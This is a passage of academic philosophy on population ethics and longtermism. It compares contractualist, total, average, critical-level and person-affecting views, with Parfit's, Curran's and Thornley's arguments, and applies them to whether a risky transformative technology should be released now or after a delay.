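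A future person can object to a small chance of grave harm, but the objection weakens as the chance shrinks. In *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025), the philosopher Emma Curran considers a new flight path that would save many passengers time but expose the only inhabitant of a remote island to a tiny risk from a falling plane. If we gave the islander's objection as much weight as an objection to certain death, we could allow hardly any useful activity that might kill someone.

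### Whether small complaints add up

A risky technology could expose billions of people to the same small danger. Scanlon's best-known example suggests that their combined complaints sometimes can't outweigh one person's much stronger complaint. In the example, Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks, and we can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. Many people think we should rescue him however many are watching, and contractualists conclude that we should compare complaints one at a time instead of adding them up.

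In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran assumes that future people have the same kinds of complaint as people alive today, which sets the non-identity problem aside. In her main case, 100 million people each have a 0.005% risk of developing a fatal disease. We can either give them all a pill that removes the risk or use an expensive treatment to cure Arthur, who will otherwise die. The pill would save about 5,000 lives.

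We can assess complaints *ex ante*, by each person's prospects before anyone knows what will happen, or *ex post*, by the harms that someone or other will suffer. *Ex ante*, Arthur faces near-certain death and everyone else faces a 0.005% risk, so his complaint is by far the strongest. *Ex post*, we can expect about 5,000 people to die without the pill, and each of their complaints is as serious as Arthur's.

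Curran then changes one detail. Suppose there is a 0.005% chance that the disease kills all 100 million people, and otherwise it kills nobody. The expected number of deaths is still 5,000, but no outcome has exactly 5,000 deaths. We must discount each of the 100 million possible complaints by 99.995%. Arthur's complaint is now the strongest on either approach.

The same would be true of a flaw in a new technology. If the flaw was certain to kill 5,000 random users, those users would have strong *ex post* complaints. If it instead had a tiny chance of killing everyone, with the same expected number of deaths, each person's complaint would be very weak. It is hard to believe that this difference makes releasing the technology so much easier to justify. Curran replies that expected numbers don't matter in themselves, and that we can tell Arthur we let him die to save 5,000 others only if we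 really expect to save them.

Some philosophers allow complaints to add up when each is serious enough compared with the strongest one on the other side. Curran tests whether a complaint is serious enough by asking whether you may refuse to bear the smaller burden when bearing it would spare someone else the larger one. It would be wrong to refuse to cross a road to help a choking child because of a minute risk that a car will hit you. So on this test, minute risks of death don't add up against a nearly certain death.

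These conclusions seem too strong. Mogensen points out that giving an identified person absolute priority would mean saving one patient instead of vaccinating a population, even if the vaccine would save millions. Curran raises a similar problem for her own argument, which favours treating one dying patient over protecting a city of 10 million people from a volcano with a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing them all. She suggests that governments could justify a whole programme of protective projects, since some of them will almost certainly save lives. She also notes that we know how to protect people from many natural disasters, while our influence on the very far future is much less reliable.

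Releasing the technology now carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, far above one in a million. Waiting ten years cuts the risk to 7%, since we have assumed that the safety work reliably has this effect. For someone who will live through the delay anyway, immediate release adds 13 percentage points to the chance of dying in a catastrophe. Someone who will certainly die within ten years without the technology has an 80% chance of survival if it is released immediately. If we compare complaints one at a time, and both people have about the same amount of life to lose, the dying person's complaint takes priority even if billions of people have the opposing complaint.

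On Curran's test, however, the smaller complaints probably do count. Most people would think you may refuse to take a 13% risk of death to save a stranger's life. If they do count, the complaints of those who would live through the delay can be added together, and the answer depends on how many people are on each side.

### When nobody is left to complain

Parfit used the name No Complainants Claim for the view that an act can't be wrong unless it wrongs someone who exists or will exist. This view is less restrictive than the narrow person-affecting view, because an act might wrong people without being worse for them. Parfit (1987) had already noted that, on contractualist theories, an act is not wrong if there are no complainants.

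If a release causes extinction, everyone it kills has a complaint, but the generations who would have lived afterwards have none because they never exist. Parfit imagined a discovery that would let us live for a thousand years but leave us unable to have children. If everyone chose to use it, human history would end when they died, and nobody would have been wronged. He thought this would be a terrible mistake, though he admitted the opposing view is not obviously false.

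Kumar allows for one kind of wrong without a victim. A society that chooses the Risky Policy acts wrongly even if nobody is alive when the waste leaks. This doesn't extend to extinction itself. Kumar does not count an interest in existing among the interests of people in a standpoint, so someone who will never exist has no objection to not existing.

Oddly, this means that a flaw which kills a few thousand people three centuries from now gives them a complaint, while one that painlessly leaves everyone infertile gives later generations none. We shouldn't infer that the second flaw is harmless or that releasing it is permissible, because people alive now could object to being made infertile, and there may be reasons to prevent extinction that don't rest on anyone's complaint. Scanlon doesn't claim that his theory covers all of morality.

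### Imposing hazards and hurrying benefits

Views based on harm or complaints give people in the further future a stronger case against a lethal flaw than against a late benefit. Curran considers an effort to bring progress forward by five years. The total gain could be very large, but each later person would probably be only slightly better off, so each has a weak claim. Views based on rights support the same conclusion, because people have a right not to be killed, but it would be strange to say that someone born in 200 years has a right to a technology five years sooner.

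Parfit accepted that it may matter more to avoid giving people reasons for regret than to give them reasons for gratitude. But he thought the difference could only be one of degree. We could avoid wronging future people by doing nothing for them, and surely we ought to do more than that.

The imbalance is much harder to defend when the people who wait lose their lives than when they lose only a bonus. Some people will be gravely ill eight years from now whichever policy the society chooses, and on Kumar's approach anyone in that position can object to a principle that requires delay. If we think killing is worse than failing to save, we can still give more weight to the victims of a flaw. But a government that stops a willing developer from supplying a cure to sick people does more than fail to save them.

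Our idea of a normal life may also explain part of the imbalance. Mogensen observes that people often think a woman should wait to avoid having a blind child, but need not wait in order to have a child with better senses than normal. A flaw that kills people at forty leaves them below what we consider a normal life, while an earlier release would mostly raise later people above it. Mogensen doubts that any standard of normality matters this much. A transformative technology makes the doubt more pressing, because if people come to live for 400 years, a flaw that kills them at 200 will be a disaster by their standards, even though we would consider 200 years a long life.

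Greaves and MacAskill have suggested that when enough value is at stake, we ought to do what is best. Mogensen rejects this. If Hiroko may conceive without waiting once, she could presumably make the same choice repeatedly, and the total loss of well-being could grow without limit while each choice remained permissible. He suggests that the good in a new life may justify creating it without requiring anyone to do so. On that view, the society could cite the good lives of later generations as a reason to accept a delay, but it would not owe them the delay. People who would die during the delay could still object.

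## Views that rank outcomes whoever lives in them

Outcome-based views can rank outcomes even when a choice determines whether later generations exist at all, because they don't depend on anyone having a complaint. Complaint-based theories offer little guidance in such cases.

We can't tell from a ranking of outcomes alone which acts are wrong. Boonin, for example, agrees that the Risky Policy makes things go much worse but still thinks we may choose it. But as Greaves points out, even theories that restrict what we may do to bring about good results need some account of which results are better.

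Let *N* be the number of people who ever live in an outcome, and *W* their average lifetime well-being. Three views then give an outcome these values:

- Total view: *N* × *W*
- Average view: *W*
- Critical-level view: *N* × (*W* − *c*), where *c* is a fixed level, usually above zero, that an extra life must exceed to make the outcome better

The table applies them to three possible futures, with a critical level of 2. The hasty and slow releases produce entirely different people.

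| Outcome | People | Level of each | Total | Average | Critical-level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty release | 100 | 5 | 500 | 5 | 300 |
| Slow release | 100 | 8 | 800 | 8 | 600 |
| Large, poor future | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | −1,000 |

All three views rank the slow release above the hasty one, although nobody lives in both outcomes. They must give the same ranking whenever two populations are the same size, because multiplying both averages by the same *N*, or subtracting the same *N* × *c*, can't change which is higher. Parfit's principle Q therefore follows from each of them. All three also support the No-Difference View, since their rankings don't depend on who lives the lives.

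The three views stop agreeing once the number of people differs. The large, poor future is the best of the three on the total view and the worst on the other two. Its critical-level score is negative, which puts it below a world where nobody ever lives, which scores zero, even though all 1,000 people have lives worth living. The average and critical-level views can also disagree with each other. Adding 100 people at level 4 to the slow release lowers the average from 8 to 6 but raises the critical-level score from 600 to 800.

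### The Repugnant Conclusion

The total view implies that, however good the lives in a population are, a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better, because its total wellbeing would be greater. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion. In his original version, the smaller population has at least ten billion people, all with a very high quality of life.

The average view avoids this, but it faces an objection that many people find at least as serious. If we add one person whose life is a torment, at level −2, to the slow release, the average falls to about 7.9. If we instead add 100 people at level 4, it falls to 6. The average view therefore implies that adding the tormented person is better than adding the 100 people with good lives. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion.

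The average view sometimes even implies that adding miserable people is an improvement. In a case Parfit called Hell Three, most people have lives much worse than nothing, and their children would suffer slightly less than they do. Having the children raises the average. Most population ethicists find this implication absurd, but Mogensen (2023) reports in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that other people are less sure. When he and his colleagues asked non-philosophers to compare concrete populations, they tended to approve of adding miserable people if this raised the average. When asked in the abstract, they tended to disapprove, but only mildly, with a mean answer of 3.31 on a scale where 1 meant very bad and 4 meant neither good nor bad.

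The critical-level view also implies the Sadistic Conclusion. With a critical level of 2, adding 100 people at level 1 lowers the score by 100, while adding one person at −2 lowers it by only 4. A large enough population just above the critical level is also still better than any smaller one. For example, 6,001 people at level 2.1 score slightly more than the slow release. We could raise the critical level until lives just above it seem good enough to make this acceptable, but the higher we set it, the wider the range of good lives whose addition makes the world worse.

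As a compromise, variable value views multiply *W* by a function of *N* that rises quickly at first and then levels off, so an extra person matters a great deal in a small population but hardly at all in a huge one. This limits the total value of poor lives, however many there are. But for large populations these views closely resemble the average view, and they too imply the Sadistic Conclusion.

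### What the impossibility theorems prove

Parfit hoped that someone would find a theory without any of these implications, which he called Theory X. A short argument shows why this is hard. If 1,900 people at level 0.5 are added to a population of 100 people at level 8, without affecting the original 100, the result is surely at least as good, since the extra people have lives worth living. A population of 2,000 people who are all at level 1 seems better still, since the total is higher (2,000 instead of 1,750) and everyone is equally well off. It follows that 2,000 people at level 1 are better than 100 people at level 8.

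Many people would reject the step that adds the 1,900. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, therefore replaces it with weaker assumptions. He proves that no ranking of populations satisfies all five of these conditions:

- **Egalitarian Dominance:** if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than everyone in the other, the first is better.
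- **General Non-Extreme Priority:** giving enough people excellent lives instead of barely good ones is at least as good as making one person slightly better off.
- **Non-Elitism:** making one well-off person slightly worse off is at least as good as leaving things alone if it raises enough worse-off people to that person's new level.
- **Weak Non-Sadism:** there is some number of people with bad lives such that adding them is never better than adding people with lives worth living, however many.
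- **Weak Quality Addition:** adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

Arrhenius also assumes that the ranking is transitive, so that if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. The ranking needn't be complete, so some populations may be impossible to compare. Finally, he assumes that only finitely many levels of well-being lie between any two, so we can get from an excellent life to a poor one in a series of small steps.

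Weak Quality Addition rules out what Arrhenius calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion, in which the larger population also includes people who suffer terribly, but it does not rule out the Repugnant Conclusion itself. The total view implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion too. For example, 100 people at level −10 and 2,000 at level 1 have a total of 1,000, which is more than the slow release's total. Someone who gives extra weight to suffering could accept the Repugnant Conclusion but reject the Very Repugnant one. The average and critical-level views violate Weak Non-Sadism, since on both views adding many mediocre lives can be worse than adding a few terrible ones.

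The theorem shows that we have to give up at least one of its assumptions, but not which one. Greaves observes that the total view satisfies every condition in the existing theorems except those that exclude the Repugnant Conclusion or a similar conclusion. Talking only about right and wrong acts instead of better and worse outcomes doesn't avoid the problem, because Arrhenius has proved similar results about what we ought to choose.

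We could also deny that small steps connect excellent lives to poor ones. Mogensen describes a "lexical" total view that gives each life two scores, one for higher goods such as autonomy and understanding and one for lower pleasures. Lower pleasures count only when two outcomes have equal totals of higher goods, so no number of lives with lower pleasures alone can outweigh a life with higher goods. But then the smallest amount of a higher good outweighs any amount of lower pleasure, which is also hard to believe.

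### Must every theory avoid the conclusion?

In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), twenty-nine philosophers and economists agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. They add that we have no reason to doubt that ethics makes sense just because the conclusion follows from many plausible principles, and that a theory's other properties matter and may be decisive. They do not endorse the conclusion, the total view or any population policy, and they leave open whether avoiding the conclusion counts in a theory's favour.

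The signatories have different reasons. Some distrust our intuitions about enormous numbers, or suspect that we imagine ourselves living in each population and choose the one we would enjoy more. Parfit (2016) replied to the worry about numbers that we may be unable to picture a trillion people, but we can understand the belief that no number of lives barely worth living would be enough.

Other signatories think rival theories have the same problem. Spears and Budolfson, in *Repugnant conclusions*, argue that every candidate theory in population economics implies some version of the conclusion. The average view does so when it includes people who have already lived. Suppose there were 10,000 of them, all at level 0. Adding the 100 people of the slow release raises the average to 0.079. Adding the 1,000 people of the large, poor future instead raises it to 0.091, so the average view now ranks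 the larger population higher.

Zuber and colleagues also suggest that theories which disagree about the Repugnant Conclusion may agree about every choice we could face. That is less reassuring when the choice concerns a transformative technology. Mogensen discusses Robin Hanson's forecast of an economy run by digital copies of human minds, in which copies that last only minutes or hours do most of the work. On the total view, such a future could be very good if those brief lives were worth living, but on a critical-level view with a high enough critical level, it would be a catastrophe.

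The statement seems right. If every theory has some implication that we find hard to accept, we can't reject one theory for its worst implication without looking at the other theories. But we still have to decide which implication is the worst.

### Parfit's last view

Parfit submitted his last paper on 1 January 2017 and died early the next morning. He regarded the draft as unfinished. It had no conclusion, and he had marked places where he meant to add material. Jeff McMahan prepared it for publication.

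In the paper, Parfit called it a bad mistake to have explained non-identity cases by impersonal principles such as Q. He now thought we could explain them by what is good for people. Following McMahan, he claimed that causing someone to have a life worth living gives that person an "existential benefit". The usual objection is that nothing can benefit us unless the alternative would have been worse for us. Parfit replied that some things are good for us in themselves, and that friendship, for example, isn't good merely because it is better than loneliness.

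Parfit supported this with the case of Sam, who will either have fifty years of suffering or never exist. It would clearly be worse if Sam existed, even though there would be no Sam for whom things were better if he didn't. Parfit argued that if a life can be bad for someone in this way, a life can also be good for someone in this way. Defenders of the procreation asymmetry need a reason to reject that step.

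Parfit's Wide Principle says that an outcome is in one way worse if it benefits people less than another outcome would have benefited people, whether or not they are the same people. Clare's child benefits from living to forty, but if she waits, a different child will benefit more. Parfit contrasted this with the Weak Narrow Principle, on which an outcome is in one way worse if it is worse for people. To test the two, he imagined three outcomes:

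| Outcome | Tom | Dick | Harry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | lives to 60 | lives to 80 | never exists |
| B | lives to 80 | never exists | lives to 60 |
| C | never exists | lives to 60 | lives to 80 |

Outcomes A, B and C each contain one life of sixty years and one of eighty. A is worse than B for Tom, B is worse than C for Harry, and C is worse than A for Dick. In each pair, the outcome that is worse for one person is better for no one by the narrow test. If nothing else matters, each outcome is worse than one of the others, so the ranking is circular. On the Wide Principle, all three are equally good, because they contain lives of the same lengths.

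Larry Temkin suggested that A is worse than B only when C is unavailable. Parfit answered that what we can bring about may affect which acts are right, but not how good an outcome is. This seems correct if an outcome's goodness depends only on what happens in it, but Temkin's view calls that assumption into question.

When two outcomes contain different numbers of people, "benefiting people more" can mean giving them a greater sum of benefits or giving each person more. Parfit's final proposal, the Wide Dual Principle, counts both as improvements. It ranks a given number of people at level 100 above twice as many at level 50, because each person gets more and the sum is the same. Parfit was less sure how to compare a population at level 100 with one twice as large at level 75.

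Parfit then compared one million people at level 1,000 with 100 billion people at level 1. The larger population has 100 times the sum of benefits, but each person in it gets a thousandth as much. He thought we could plausibly judge the smaller population to be better, and inferred that the Dual Principle doesn't imply the Repugnant Conclusion.

That is true, but the principle doesn't rule out the Repugnant Conclusion either. The conclusion would follow if we added the sum of benefits to a fixed multiple of the average, because the sum can grow without limit while the smaller population's advantage in the average stays the same. Replacing 100 billion with a large enough number would then reverse Parfit's verdict. He acknowledged that more complicated arguments might still lead to the conclusion. To block them, he suggested we also believe that no increase in the sum of benefits can outweigh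 a great loss in the quality of people's lives. Avoiding the conclusion would then depend mostly on this belief, which he said little in the paper to defend.

### A thousand years of life and no children

The paper opens with a discovery that would let everyone live for a thousand years but leave them unable to have children. Suppose an ordinary life lasts eighty years and is at level 8, and a thousand-year life is proportionally better, at level 100. Without the discovery, humanity continues in generations of equal size. The table shows how long it must continue for survival to be the better outcome, leaving aside people who have already died.

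| View | Score per person with thousand-year lives | Score per person in each ordinary generation | Generations needed, including the present one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 8 | 13 |
| Critical level of 2 | 98 | 6 | 17 |
| Average | 100 | 8 | no number is enough |

If a new generation is born every thirty years, the seventeenth arrives in less than five centuries. So on the total and critical-level views, ending human history would be a mistake unless it was going to end fairly soon anyway. The critical-level view is slightly more favourable to long lives because it subtracts *c* once for every person. Mogensen notes that some philosophers adopt a positive critical level partly to give weight to longevity.

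On the average view, nothing is wrong with the exchange, because a million years of good eighty-year lives cannot make up for each person's shorter life. Even people who care deeply about longevity will probably find this hard to accept.

Parfit rejected the exchange because survival would do so much good for so many future people, but this reason appeals only to the sum of benefits. On the other half of his Dual Principle, the thousand-year lives are better, since each contains more than twelve times as much good. His view that it is better for one person to live to eighty than for two people to live to forty also tends to favour the longer lives. He could still say that the loss to everyone together is greater, but he would have to limit his further belief about quality to cases where people's lives become poor. If that belief covered any large fall in quality, including one from level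 100 to level 8, it would favour ending human history.

Parfit's case closely resembles a technology that offers longer lives at the risk of extinction, because people now alive receive the benefit and later people may never exist. In his case, though, extinction is certain, everyone has chosen it, and nobody dies early. A failed release of the technology would kill people, many of whom never agreed to the risk, while a successful one could give us both long lives and descendants. Parfit's case leaves out these two important features, but it lets us consider the loss of future generations separately from the deaths of people now alive.

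### When extinction is worse

On the total view, extinction is worse than survival if the lives it prevents would contain more good than bad. Most of the loss could then come from the huge number of people who would never live. On the critical-level view, extinction is worse only if those lives would on average exceed the critical level. If survival led to the large, poor future in the first table, extinction would be better on this view.

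On the average view, the number of lives doesn't matter in itself, so extinction is bad only if later lives would have raised the average. But Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that the difference between views like this and additive ones shrinks when enough lives are unaffected by our choice. The average view then closely resembles a critical-level view, with the critical level set at the average of those unaffected lives. In the example with 10,000 past people at level 0, the critical level is zero, so the average view ranks the two additions as the total view does.

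The unaffected lives may include those of animals. Mogensen points out that wild animals make up the vast majority of creatures with morally important interests that have ever lived on Earth. If their lives were on average worse than nothing, even somewhat bad human lives could raise the average, so the average view could count human survival as good.

Animals also complicate the total view. The usual argument that extinction would be terrible on this view considers only human lives, but human survival means fewer wild animals and more farmed ones, and it is unclear whether many of these animals have lives worth living. American farms produced nearly nine billion chickens for meat in 2007, and Mogensen cites writers who disagree about whether such lives are worth living.

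### A delay that only changes the dates

Greaves defines an outcome as covering the whole of history. If a delay only makes lives happen ten years later, without changing their number or quality, none of the three views counts it as a loss.

A real delay would usually do more than that, because some people would die before the release. Setting aside changes in risk for now, suppose that releasing the technology now leads to 1,000 people at level 8, and that a delay leaves 100 of them at level 5. Humanity might still end on the same date, or the whole period after the release might shift later, so that another 100 people live at level 8.

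| Outcome | Total | Average | Critical level of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 8,000 | 8 | 6,000 |
| Same lives, ten years later | 8,000 | 8 | 6,000 |
| Delay, with the same end date | 7,700 | 7.7 | 5,700 |
| Delay, with a later end date | 8,500 | 7.7 | 6,300 |

If the end date is fixed, the delay is a loss according to all three views. If the end date moves back too, the delay is an improvement according to the total and critical-level views, because more people live overall. This doesn't help the 100 people who miss out, but on these views the good lives of others can make up for their loss.

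Parfit accepted this as a ranking of outcomes but doubted that it always tells us what to do. In one of his cases, either Jack will live to seventy and Jane to eighty, or Jack will live to seventy-one and Sally to sixty. Parfit thought the first outcome better, because Jane would live twenty years longer than Sally, and this matters more than Jack's extra year. But if Jack is now seventy and about to die, and neither woman exists yet, Parfit found it fairly plausible that we ought to save Jack, even though this would make the outcome worse. Someone could likewise agree that a delay has the better outcome and still think that the society ought to save the people who are dying now. But Parfit warned that if each generation put its own members first in this way, together they might wreck the Earth.

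## Views that give special weight to particular people

If we ought to save Jack even though this makes the outcome worse, the reason is presumably that he already exists and Jane and Sally don't. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley groups together the views on which such facts affect how much a person's welfare matters. On some of these views, it matters when a person exists, and on others, whether that person would also exist if we chose differently. Writers often call all of these views "person-affecting", but the views have different implications for nearly everyone born after the release of a powerful technology.

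### Present, necessary and actual people

Presentists hold that only people alive at the time of the choice count. In the running example, they would weigh the danger that a failed release kills us against the deaths from age and disease while the society waits, as Bostrom does for existing people. This restriction is hard to accept even where identity isn't in question, because it implies that Parfit's lazy technician does nothing wrong. None of the leak's victims has been born yet, although all of them will exist whatever he does. The answer also changes over time. At current birth rates, more than a billion children would be born during a ten-year delay. Presentists would ignore these children when deciding whether to wait, but count them fully when later deciding whether to release.

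Necessitarians count everyone who will exist whatever we choose, including people not yet born, so they can condemn the technician. But when the choice is about the pace of technology, the non-identity problem means they count almost nobody whom presentists don't. About 130 million children are born each year. Even if an early release took a year to disturb the timing of every conception, the children conceived in that year would add less than 2% to the eight billion people already alive. If the release failed immediately and killed everyone, those children wouldn't exist either. Necessitarians also have no objection, on the child's behalf, to creating a child whose whole life would be agony, since that child won't exist if we choose otherwise.

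Actualists count everyone who does or will in fact exist, so we can't know exactly who counts until we have chosen. Suppose we are deciding whether to create Parfit's Sam, who would suffer for fifty years. If we create him, his suffering counts and we have acted wrongly. If we don't, there is no suffering to count, so creating him would apparently have been fine. The running example raises a similar puzzle. If existing can be good for people, those born after a successful early release can say that it was better for them than waiting. If the society waits, a different group of people can say the same about the delay. The people each policy creates would support it, so their support doesn't help a society that hasn't yet chosen.

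### Minimising harm

We can ask which losses count instead of which people count. Melinda Roberts calls her version of this idea variabilism. On her view everyone matters, but only some of their losses do. A loss counts only if the person exists in the outcome in which they suffer it, so the loss of never existing doesn't count.

Meacham develops a numerical view in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* and compares it to Roberts's earlier work. On this view, a person's "peak" is the highest level of well-being they have in any available outcome, with non-existence scored as zero. To calculate the harm an option does, we take the gap between each person's peak and their well-being in that option, and add up the gaps for everyone who exists in it. We may choose an option only if no other option does less harm.

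If Clare's two possible children are different people, neither falls below their peak, so this rule lets Clare do as she likes. Meacham avoids this result by changing how we match people across outcomes. He starts from David Lewis's theory that what could have happened to you depends on which people in other possible histories are your "counterparts", meaning the ones who resemble you in relevant ways. For moral purposes, Meacham proposes these rules:

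- We match each person in one outcome with at most one person in another, and never match two people with the same person.
- We match people who already exist at the time of the choice with themselves.
- We match as many of the others as possible.
- If several ways of matching remain, we use one that makes the harm as small as possible.

Clare's child who dies at forty is then a counterpart of the child who would have lived to eighty, and conceiving now does forty years' worth of harm. The table applies both versions of the view only to people born after a release.

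| Outcome | Later people | Harm with ordinary identity | Harm with Meacham's matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty release | 100 at level 5 | 0 | 300 |
| Slow release | 100 at level 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Painless extinction | none | 0 | 0 |

With matching, the view implies that the hasty release is wrong and also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. If we could create either ten people at level 100 or a vast crowd at level 1, ten members of the crowd would each be 99 units below their peak, so creating the crowd would do 990 units of harm.

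We might object that nobody in the hasty release could have had a life at level 8. Meacham concedes that it would be reasonable to call his view merely "person-affecting-ish" if we keep ordinary identity for other purposes. His matching rules make the concern behind the *de dicto* reading of "her child" more precise, but they don't show that any particular person is worse off.

The last row of the table is more troubling. Extinction does no harm to the people who would have lived later, because they never exist. If survival would lead to even one life below zero, it would do some harm, so painless extinction would be required, other things being equal. Meacham gives the example of a choice between creating nobody and creating two people, one at +5 and the other at −5. On his view, we must create nobody.

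This problem can arise even when all the lives would be very good. Suppose a couple could have either no children or two, and that, depending on how they divide their attention, the children would have welfare levels of 90 and 100 or of 95 and 94. If we match the children across these two outcomes in the way that minimises harm, the first division does 4 units of harm and the second does 5. Having no children does none, so the couple must remain childless.

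### The procreation asymmetry

Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". Few philosophers are neutral about making miserable people. Together, these attitudes give the procreation asymmetry, the view that we have reason not to create people with miserable lives but no reason, for their sake, to create people with happy ones. Its appeal comes largely from the thought that a miserable child has a complaint against whoever created it, while a child who would have been happy but is never created has no complaint against anyone.

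If Parfit was right about Sam, we can't defend the asymmetry by saying that a miserable life can be bad for someone but a happy life can't be good for someone. He thought the most we could say is that our reasons not to harm people are stronger than our reasons to benefit them.

Johann Frick's *Conditional Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry* (2020) defends the asymmetry in a way that is compatible with Parfit's point about harms and benefits. Frick compares creating a person to making a promise. We have reason to keep any promise we make and not to make one we know we'll break, but we don't have reason to make promises just so that we can keep them. Similarly, Frick thinks that our reason to make a person's life go well applies only if the person exists. On this view, we don't have reason to create happy people just to meet the standard of making a person's life go well, but we do have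 reason not to create someone miserable, because we would be certain to fail that standard. For cases like Clare's, Frick adds a Selection Requirement: when we choose between two possible people, we have reason to create the one for whom we can better meet the standard.

Comparing happiness to a kept promise explains why someone might find the asymmetry natural, but a critic can reply that the two are not much alike. Many people would think that a world without happy lives lacks something good, whereas a world where no one makes promises is no worse for having no kept ones.

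Frick's account also has difficulty with mixed cases. If good lives give us no reason to create them, it is unclear what could outweigh the reason against creating the few bad lives that any large population will contain. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, suggests an answer based on Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that only justify it. In Thomas's example, Adam can exist alone at welfare level 10, or we can also create Eve and Cain, who will have good lives, and Abel, who will be at level −1. Eve's and Cain's good lives may justify creating all three without requiring it. This is similar to Mogensen's suggestion about the good in a new life, and defenders of the asymmetry seem to need it to avoid forbidding nearly all procreation.

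John Broome gave the name "intuition of neutrality" to the view that adding good lives is neutral. In *Weighing Lives* (2004), he argued that we can't easily state this view as a claim about which outcomes are better. Suppose Adam's wellbeing is at level 10 and we could add Eve at level 5 or level 8. If each addition leaves the world exactly as good as before, the two worlds with Eve must be equally good. But the world with Eve at level 8 is better, because she is better off and Adam is no worse off.

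We could say instead that worlds with and without Eve can't be ranked. Broome replied that neutrality then becomes "greedy", because it cancels out real losses. Suppose that creating Eve at level 8 would lower Adam from level 10 to level 9. A world with levels 9 and 8 seems better than one with levels 10 and 5, since Eve gains more than Adam loses. If the world with levels 9 and 8 were worse than one where Adam lives alone at level 10, the world with levels 10 and 5 would be worse than that too, and adding Eve at level 5 would not be neutral. We therefore have to say that lowering Adam to 9 while adding Eve at 8 doesn't make things worse. By the same reasoning, a delay that leads to some people's deaths might not be worse if it also led to extra births.

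Defenders can avoid much of this by making neutrality a claim about what we may do rather than about which outcome is better. They can then say, without comparing the resulting worlds, that we may decline to create Eve.

### Thornley's dilemma

Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, tries to refute neutrality in that form as well. The target is any view on which we are permitted but not required, all else being equal, to create people with good lives. Suppose we must create either Amy at level 1 or Bobby at level 100. Thornley calls a neutral view "narrow" if it lets us create Amy and "wide" if it requires us to create Bobby. (Parfit's Wide Principle isn't wide in this sense, because it isn't neutral about extra good lives.)

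Against narrow views, Thornley adds a third option:

| Option | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | never exists |
| 2 | never exists | 100 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |

If a narrow view still permits option 1, it lets us choose an outcome worse for Amy than option 3, even though option 3 would harm nobody in option 1 and its only other effect would be to add a good life. If it permits option 3, it lets us lower Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 to add a mediocre life. Even the total view forbids that, since 100 is more than 20. If it permits only option 2, then adding option 3, which is itself wrong, makes the previously permissible option 1 wrong. Thornley compares this to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie instead of blueberry, then switched to blueberry when the waiter said that there was also cherry.

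The last answer is probably the best one for a narrow view. With ordinary identity, Meacham's rule gives this answer, because the three options do 9, 0 and 90 units of harm. The explanation is that Amy can complain about being at level 1 only when we could have put her at level 10. Thornley replies that creating Bobby instead does nothing for Amy, because her complaint has led to her never existing. But on a complaint-based view, we need to ask only whether we could justify option 1 to Amy if we chose it, not whether she would gain from our switching to option 2.

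A new option also often changes what we may do. Parfit noted that we may refuse to save one stranger at great risk to ourselves, but that if we could save two at the same risk, it would be wrong to save only one. We may choose the new option in Parfit's case, but in Thornley's case the new option is itself wrong, and it remains a peculiar feature of the view that such an option changes what we may do.

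Against wide views, Thornley imagines two levers. Pulling the first creates Amy at level 1. Bobby will come into existence at level 100 unless we pull the second. The argument has these steps:

1. If the levers are tied together, so that we must pull both or neither, a wide view implies that pulling both is wrong.
2. Untying them makes no difference to whether pulling both is wrong.
3. Pulling the first lever is not wrong, since it gives Amy a good life and we can still let Bobby exist.
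4. So if we have pulled the first lever, pulling the second is wrong.
5. Whether it is wrong to pull the second lever doesn't depend on what we did earlier.
6. So pulling the second lever is always wrong, and we are required to let Bobby come into existence.

The conclusion contradicts neutrality, so a defender of a wide view must reject step 2, 3 or 5. Someone who rejects step 2 can point out that untying the levers lets us create both people or neither, which we couldn't do before. But a parent who could have one child now and another later also has these options. The view would then permit that parent to have only the worse-off child, even though wide views are meant to explain why people like Clare should wait. Meacham's view has this implication, because once Amy exists, declining to create Bobby harms nobody.

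Rejecting step 3 would mean that people mustn't have children until they can give a child the best life they will ever be able to give. Rejecting step 5 would make our duties depend on our past choices about children. On that view, it might be wrong for someone to have a child now, however wonderful the child's life would be, because they once declined to have a child whose life would have been even better.

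Defenders of wide views can reply that the problem is less specific to their views than it appears, because similar puzzles arise whenever two options are hard to rank. Suppose neither of two careers is better for you. You could reasonably switch from the first to the second, and later from the second to a slightly worse-paid version of the first. Each switch seems permissible, but together they leave you worse off. We might say that you should have followed a better plan, and say the same about someone who knew about both levers and created only Amy. The comparison is imperfect, though, because you lose some pay in the career case, while nobody is worse off because of the bad plan in the lever case.

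If Thornley's argument succeeds, it shows only that exact neutrality is false. We would have some reason to create people with good lives, but it might be far weaker than our reason to save people who already exist. Thornley infers that governments should probably do more to prevent extinction. How much more depends on the strength of our reason to create people, which the argument does not establish.

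### What these views imply when outcomes are uncertain

So far we have mostly assumed that we know what each option will lead to. Thomas extends these views to uncertain choices with three principles. Under the first, we should treat two choices alike if each person has the same chance of every pair of fates in both. A pair consists of the person's level under one option and their level under the other. It then makes no difference whether people's fates are linked, so a 0.005% chance of killing 100 million people is no easier to justify than killing 5,000 of them at random. Curran, as we saw, denies this. Under the second principle, it doesn't matter which people have which fates, and under the third, it doesn't matter if we multiply the number of people with each pattern of fates.

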